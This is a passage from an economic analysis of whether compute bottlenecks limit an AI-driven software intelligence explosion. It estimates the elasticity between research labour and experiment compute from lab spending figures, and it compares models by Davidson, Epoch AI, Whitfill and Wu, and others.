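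The adjustment for MiniMax is uncertain, mainly because of its video model Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu put the cost of that model's final run at $5 million to $51 million, with a middle estimate of $18 million. The low end would give MiniMax a staff share of about 28%, and the high end about 38%.

These are better measures of the researcher share than anything available for Anthropic, but they cover only one period for each company, so there is no change from which to calculate σ. Comparing the two companies doesn't help much, because they may have faced similar chip prices and any difference in their shares could reflect different kinds of research. A company behind the frontier can also learn from the leaders' results instead of running its own experiments. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to learn from them.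 Such copying can reduce the need for both researchers and experiments, and the accounts don't show it as spending on either.

The R&D compute figures need checking before anyone adds a second period. Epoch AI's table gives $142 million for MiniMax over nine months, whereas Denain and Wu give $141 million for the twelve months ending on the same date. They can't both be right, because MiniMax's spending in the last quarter of 2024 would have to be negative. For Z.ai, the table gives $183 million for the first half of 2025, and Denain and Wu give $216 million for the year ending on the same date. That would leave only $33 million for the second half of 2024, followed by a 5.5-fold jump in the next six months. This is possible, but it seems at least as likely that one of the figures covers different months than stated.

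Such a mistake could easily be larger than the effect an analyst wants to measure. If MiniMax's $141 million covers twelve months at an even rate, it spent about $106 million in nine months, and its staff share was 31% instead of 25%. If the analyst used the wrong figure for one year and the right one for the next, while compute became 30% cheaper relative to pay, the estimate of σ would be off by about 0.8.

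### OpenAI's spending in 2024

Published figures for OpenAI's research compute in 2024 differ mainly because they count different things. Press reports give $1 billion for research. If that is one year's share of a cost OpenAI spread over two years, the full cost was $2 billion. Adding the $3 billion for training gives Epoch AI's figure of $5 billion for all R&D compute.

Companies pay for a model's training months before they release it, so Denain and Wu also matched each period's spending with models released one quarter later. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, therefore counts towards OpenAI's final runs for 2024.

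Whitfill used a spending ratio of 0.7 for OpenAI, which implies about $700 million for staff if research compute was $1 billion. The same staff spending gives very different shares under the other definitions.

| Definition of experiment compute | Amount | Staff share |
|---|---|---|
| Research, as the press reported it | $1 billion | 41% |
| Research, if the cost was spread over two years | $2 billion | 26% |
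| All R&D compute except final runs | $4.5 billion | 13% |
| All R&D compute | $5 billion | 12% |

The true figure probably lies between the second and third rows, because some of what OpenAI calls training must be experiments, and some must be generating data or training models it never released. An analyst could estimate σ with any of these definitions if its relation to true experiment compute stayed constant, but switching definitions between years would distort the estimate. Suppose the analyst used the definition that gives $1 billion for 2024, then switched for 2025 to the one that gives $4.5 billion for 2024. If compute became 30% cheaper relative to pay, the estimate of σ would be too high by 4.2.

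Later figures for OpenAI cover all compute, including what it uses to serve customers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about seven times the $7 billion it spent in 2024. Staff costs would have to reach about $5 billion for the staff share of spending to stay the same. Even if both figures were known exactly, the staff share could fall because customers used ChatGPT more.

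### What the accounts exclude

Ruling out a value of σ requires knowing the changes in both the researcher share and relative prices precisely enough to show that they are inconsistent with that value. Data from a single period can't rule out any value, because the weight γ in the production function can be chosen to fit any share.

| Company and period | Staff share | Missing data | Does it exclude any σ? |
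|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 19% to 26%, with all compute | Research compute, research staff, price of compute, pay for new hires | No. The direction of the price change is uncertain, and other hiring could explain the rise |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 to third quarter | 26% to 15%, with all compute | The same, and how much more short-term compute cost | No. Dearer compute would exclude a σ of 1 or more only if customers did not cause the fall |
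| Anthropic, 2025 | 21% to 41%, with R&D compute | Exact staff costs, a second year | No |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 25%, or about 30% without final runs | Research staff, a second period, prices | No |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 28%, or about 31% without final runs | Research staff, its own hardware, a second period, prices | No |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 12% to 41%, depending on the definition | A consistent definition, research staff, a second year, prices | No |

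## What an estimated elasticity implies for AI research done by AI

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* predicts that soon after AI systems can do all of a researcher's work, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human researchers today. How much this labour would add to a lab's research with the same chips depends on σ and on the share of its research budget already spent on compute.

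### The ceiling on research effort

As before, measure compute, labour and effort relative to their starting levels, so that γ is compute's share of spending. If compute stays fixed while labour L grows, the CES function becomes:

F = [γ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. That leaves γ^(1/ρ), and because 1/ρ equals −σ/(1 − σ):

maximum effort = (compute share)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

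The table shows how effort grows for a lab that spends half its research budget on compute.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.714 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.833 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 56 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

Small errors in σ matter so much because the exponent σ/(1 − σ) grows without limit as σ approaches 1. It is 1 when σ is 0.5, 9 when σ is 0.9 and 19 when σ is 0.95. Suppose an analyst estimates σ at 0.7 with a standard error of 0.15, which is more precise than current data allow. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to just under 1, so the ceiling on effort could be anywhere from 1.6 times today's level to too high to matter in practice. The range is narrower for a finite increase in labour, with 1,000 times as much labour raising effort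 between 1.6-fold and about 31-fold.

The ceiling also depends on compute's share of spending. At a σ of 0.9, the ceiling falls from 512 to 115 if compute takes 59% of spending, and to 13 if compute takes 75%. If a lab doesn't minimise its costs, using the spending share adds a further error. On the guesses about Anthropic discussed earlier, compute takes about 78% of research spending but has a weight of 29%. At a σ of 0.7, the ceiling is 1.8 using the spending share and 18 using the weight.

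Whitfill and Wu's two estimates from four labs span almost every possibility. There is no ceiling if σ is 2.58, their figure for calculations. If σ is zero, which is consistent with their figure for frontier experiments, the ceiling is 1, so extra researchers would add nothing.

### Conditions for an explosion

A ceiling limits how much effort a lab can put in at any moment. Whether research accelerates over time also depends on how each improvement affects the search for the next one. Whitfill and Wu model this as:

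yearly gain in A = constant × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the lab's algorithms. The exponent φ (phi) reflects how past progress affects new progress. If φ is above 1, a given percentage improvement gets easier to find as algorithms improve, and if φ is below 1, it gets harder. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling research effort only doubles the pace of progress.

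Suppose the lab then develops an AI that can fully replace a human researcher. Its research labour becomes:

L = H + A × I/c

H is human labour, I is the inference compute that runs the AI researchers, and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs at the starting quality of algorithms. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu hold everything except A fixed and ask when A's growth becomes explosive.

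| σ | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

Once AI labour is abundant, A increases at a rate proportional to a power of A, and the left side of each condition is that power. If the power is 2, each doubling of A takes half as long as the one before, so A would become infinite in a finite time. If it is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before.

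When σ is below 1, effort approaches its ceiling, and only A^φ can sustain the acceleration. But if φ were above 1, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. When σ is 1, AI labour raises effort with an exponent of 1 − γ. When σ is above 1, effort eventually grows in proportion to labour, so the full λ applies.

Even if researchers and compute are substitutes, ideas could get harder to find so quickly that there is no explosion. Economists often combine the exponents λ and φ into the returns to research, r = λ/(1 − φ). When φ is below 1, an explosion requires r > 1 if σ is above 1, and r > 1/(1 − γ) if σ equals 1.

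Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates r at 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish, with a standard error of 0.15. The paper's median estimates for four other areas of software, including computer vision, are above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. Chess has the best data, so Epoch AI gives it the most weight.

The required returns, r, are much higher if σ is exactly 1. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put compute's share at about two thirds, so r has to exceed 3, and all their central estimates are below that. Davidson also assumed a σ of 1 in earlier work, but he considers the returns to AI software research comfortably high enough for an explosion. They would therefore still disagree even if σ were known exactly.

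### If better algorithms make experiments cheaper

Davidson objected to the condition for complements in a comment on the early version of the study. More efficient algorithms let a lab run more AI researchers, but they can also let it run more experiments on the same chips. If both inputs grow with A, and human labour is negligible by comparison, the equation becomes:

yearly gain in A = constant × A^φ × F(A × K, A × I/c)^λ

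Because F has constant returns to scale, multiplying both inputs by A multiplies effort by A:

yearly gain in A = constant × A^(φ + λ) × F(K, I/c)^λ

The condition for an explosion is now φ + λ > 1, whatever the value of σ. An explosion is possible even when the inputs are complements, because neither falls behind the other. The earlier ceiling also rises as each chip supports more experiments, so it no longer limits research over time.

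Whitfill and Wu agreed that this was a good point if the same algorithmic progress helps with both inputs. Another reader doubted that it would, because experiments mostly involve training models, whereas AIs doing research mostly use compute to run trained ones.

Whitfill then worked out what happens if the two kinds of efficiency improve at different rates. If researchers and experiments are complements, the slower kind generally holds back the other, so both need high enough returns for an explosion. If they are substitutes, only one needs them. In this version of the model, σ matters only when one kind of efficiency would explode and the other would not. Whitfill said this had changed his view.

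The argument is less straightforward for frontier experiments, because better algorithms don't let a lab run more of them as long as its largest models keep getting more capable. Davidson replied that a lab could pause making its largest models more capable and use better algorithms to train equally capable ones with less compute. It could then use the resulting large number of AI researchers to work on more capable systems. Whitfill said he needed to think more about this, and the later paper kept the original three conditions.

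Davidson's reply seems sound if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed capability. But if the value of new ideas only becomes clear in ever larger models, holding frontier capability fixed also prevents researchers from learning much of what they need. Epoch AI similarly warns in its 2024 analysis of the returns to research that its simple model, in which only cognitive labour drives progress, overstates the case for an explosion if better software doesn't greatly reduce the compute needed for experiments.

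### A sixfold limit, or a much higher one?

The best-known argument for a tight compute bottleneck comes from Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Epoch AI argues that research needs both thinking and experimental data, and that thinking alone is unlikely to produce many orders of magnitude of progress. Among the areas of software it considers, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that experiments matter, though not as proof that they are complements to researchers.

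The article acknowledges that there is no good estimate of σ for AI research. As an example, it uses 0.7, a figure for labour and capital in US manufacturing. It argues that with this σ, an explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. It doesn't rule out a σ of 1 or more, but argues that an explosion is unlikely by default.

In his article for Forethought, Davidson tried to reconstruct the calculation. He set ρ at −0.4, which corresponds to a σ of 0.714, and gave compute and labour equal weight. With these values, research could never go more than about 5.7 times as fast as today. Davidson's figure is a limit on speed, whereas Epoch AI's tenfold figure concerns total improvement.

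The model above can connect the two. Suppose AI labour raises effort to m times its current level and experiments don't get cheaper. Progress speeds up at first, but then slows as ideas get harder to find. It is back to its starting pace when:

total improvement in A = m^r

If m is 5.7 and r is 1, that happens after a 5.7-fold improvement, which fits Epoch AI's claim of less than tenfold. If r is 1.5 instead, it happens after a 14-fold improvement, so the claim depends on the returns to research as well as on σ.

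Epoch AI also argues that automating much of the programming in research had brought only marginal gains. METR's later assessment of how much AI has sped up progress at Anthropic weakens that evidence.

Davidson argues for a higher limit by estimating the limit directly and then inferring σ from it. He asks how much faster research could go if a lab suddenly had trillions of superintelligent researchers and the same chips. They could choose better experiments, run them at smaller scales, stop the unpromising ones early and optimise all the software involved. He finds a limit below ten times today's pace implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. With equal weights, a limit of 30 requires a σ of 0.83, so he thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

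This value of σ comes from a judgement about the ceiling, not from an independent measurement. It also depends on the weights. If compute has a weight of two thirds instead of one half, a 30-fold ceiling requires a σ of about 0.89.

He adds that not every route to better AI has to work for a lab to make progress. If some kinds of research need fewer large experiments than others, AI researchers can concentrate on those. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* points out that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute. The routes that are still open when compute is scarce may therefore not lead to advances of that size.

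Davidson concludes that compute probably won't prevent the early stages of an explosion but could well stop it after a few orders of magnitude of progress. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware, and puts the chance of one at 10% to 40%.

He also argues that values of σ between 0.83 and 1 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table above suggests that the results diverge sooner. They are close for a tenfold increase in labour, but a thousandfold increase raises effort 10-fold at a σ of 0.83 and 32-fold at a σ of 1.

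### Outside the range of past budgets

All these predictions apply a formula far outside the range of the data. According to Davidson, estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour often come from settings where the ratio of the two varies only about twofold. The ratio of compute to researchers in AI labs has changed much more, but whether those changes help predict the effects of automation depends on the unit used to measure compute.

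If compute should be measured in calculations, compute per researcher has risen steeply, and automation would lower it. One critic of the CES model estimated that experiment compute had grown about 100 million-fold in 13 years, while research labour had grown 1,000- to 10,000-fold. On those figures, a thousandfold increase in labour would only return the ratio of compute to labour to a level the field has already passed through. If compute should instead be measured in frontier experiments, experiments per researcher have probably been falling, and automation would push them far below anything in the data.

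The same growth figures are a problem for anyone who believes in a constant σ well below 1. For a cost-minimising lab with stable productivity:

spending ratio = [(1 − γ)/γ] × (K/L)^((1 − σ)/σ)

Suppose labs once divided their research spending equally between researchers and compute, and compute per researcher then rose 10,000-fold. Researchers should now take 98% of spending if σ is 0.7, and 74% even if σ is 0.9. None of the available figures for AI labs put researchers' share near these levels, and in most of them compute appears to take more than half. Researchers at these labs also still ask for more compute, which would be odd if extra compute had become almost worthless.

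Davidson found this argument fairly compelling when compute means calculations, and it moved him further towards a σ above 0.83. But he thought it was much weaker when compute means frontier experiments. The number of these experiments may have stayed roughly constant or fallen slightly, while research labour might have grown about tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and lower average quality. With a σ of 0.714, a tenfold rise in labour per experiment would increase compute's share of spending from 50% to about 72%, which is a large shift but not an absurd one.

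The critic's argument therefore counts against a low σ for calculations more than against compute bottlenecks in general. A change in relative productivity could also make a low σ consistent with the past, but the change would have to be very large and might not continue after automation.

Past budgets are also weak evidence about AI researchers because they cover only human ones. A lab could hire more people, but not people who think ten times as fast. One very fast researcher can work through a series of steps that each depend on the last, which ten ordinary researchers can't easily divide among themselves. But Ho and Whitfill point out that some experiments have to follow others, so even infinitely many brilliant researchers would have to wait for results.

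Better judgement might matter more than speed. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was sixfold, slightly more than the 5.7-fold ceiling on the speed-up from unlimited labour, and it reflects differences among humans alone. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but anyone who accepts them has to either reject that ceiling or treat better researchers as more than extra labour.

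AI researchers could also raise σ by inventing methods that suit plentiful labour. Human organisations may need years or decades for this, but Davidson argues that fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. If so, a long-run σ is the better one to use, even for a rapid explosion.

But σ could also fall as labour becomes more plentiful, because the easiest ways to economise on compute would run out. Whitfill has raised the possibility that growth is explosive for a time and then fades once σ drops below 1. A single value of σ estimated from budgets for human researchers would not capture that change.

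### How models from 2026 handle compute

Cunningham and colleagues separate three inputs that earlier models often combined: human labour, experiment compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers. They also avoid having to know σ to judge whether progress can sustain its own acceleration now. With compute and human labour fixed, it can if:

(returns to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1

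They estimate the first term at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The condition then holds if a one-point gain on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

For a rough comparison, they spread Anthropic staff's reported fourfold productivity gain over the 16 points that Claude models gained after February 2025. Even with the fourfold figure, which they consider an overestimate, this gives about 9% a point, below the threshold. They also think the effect has been growing, so its current value could be higher than this average.

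σ determines how long such an acceleration could last. If experiment compute and labour are complements, the effect of better AI on research effort shrinks as researchers run short of compute. A lab could be above the threshold today and fall below it later without any change in σ. Cunningham and colleagues also model a way out of the bottleneck, in which better AI brings in more revenue and the lab uses it to buy chips. That is no longer an explosion from software alone, and its speed depends on how fast the lab can get new hardware.

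*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do. An intelligence explosion requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough and the cost of running AI to fall fast enough. The paper sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that allow for uncertainty in all the inputs.

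Learning the exact elasticity would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in this model. The rate at which AI becomes cheaper to run accounts for 45%. The elasticity matters little because it affects only how fast AI must take over human tasks for an explosion to occur, and the central estimate of how fast AI takes them over is high enough even if the elasticity is zero.

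The σ for researchers and experiment compute can still matter. The elasticity in the paper describes how well one research task can replace another, and the model assumes that ideas get harder to find but leaves out experiment compute. If the model included a fixed amount of experiment compute as a complement to labour, and better algorithms didn't make that compute more productive, the share of simulations with an explosion would fall from 49% to zero.
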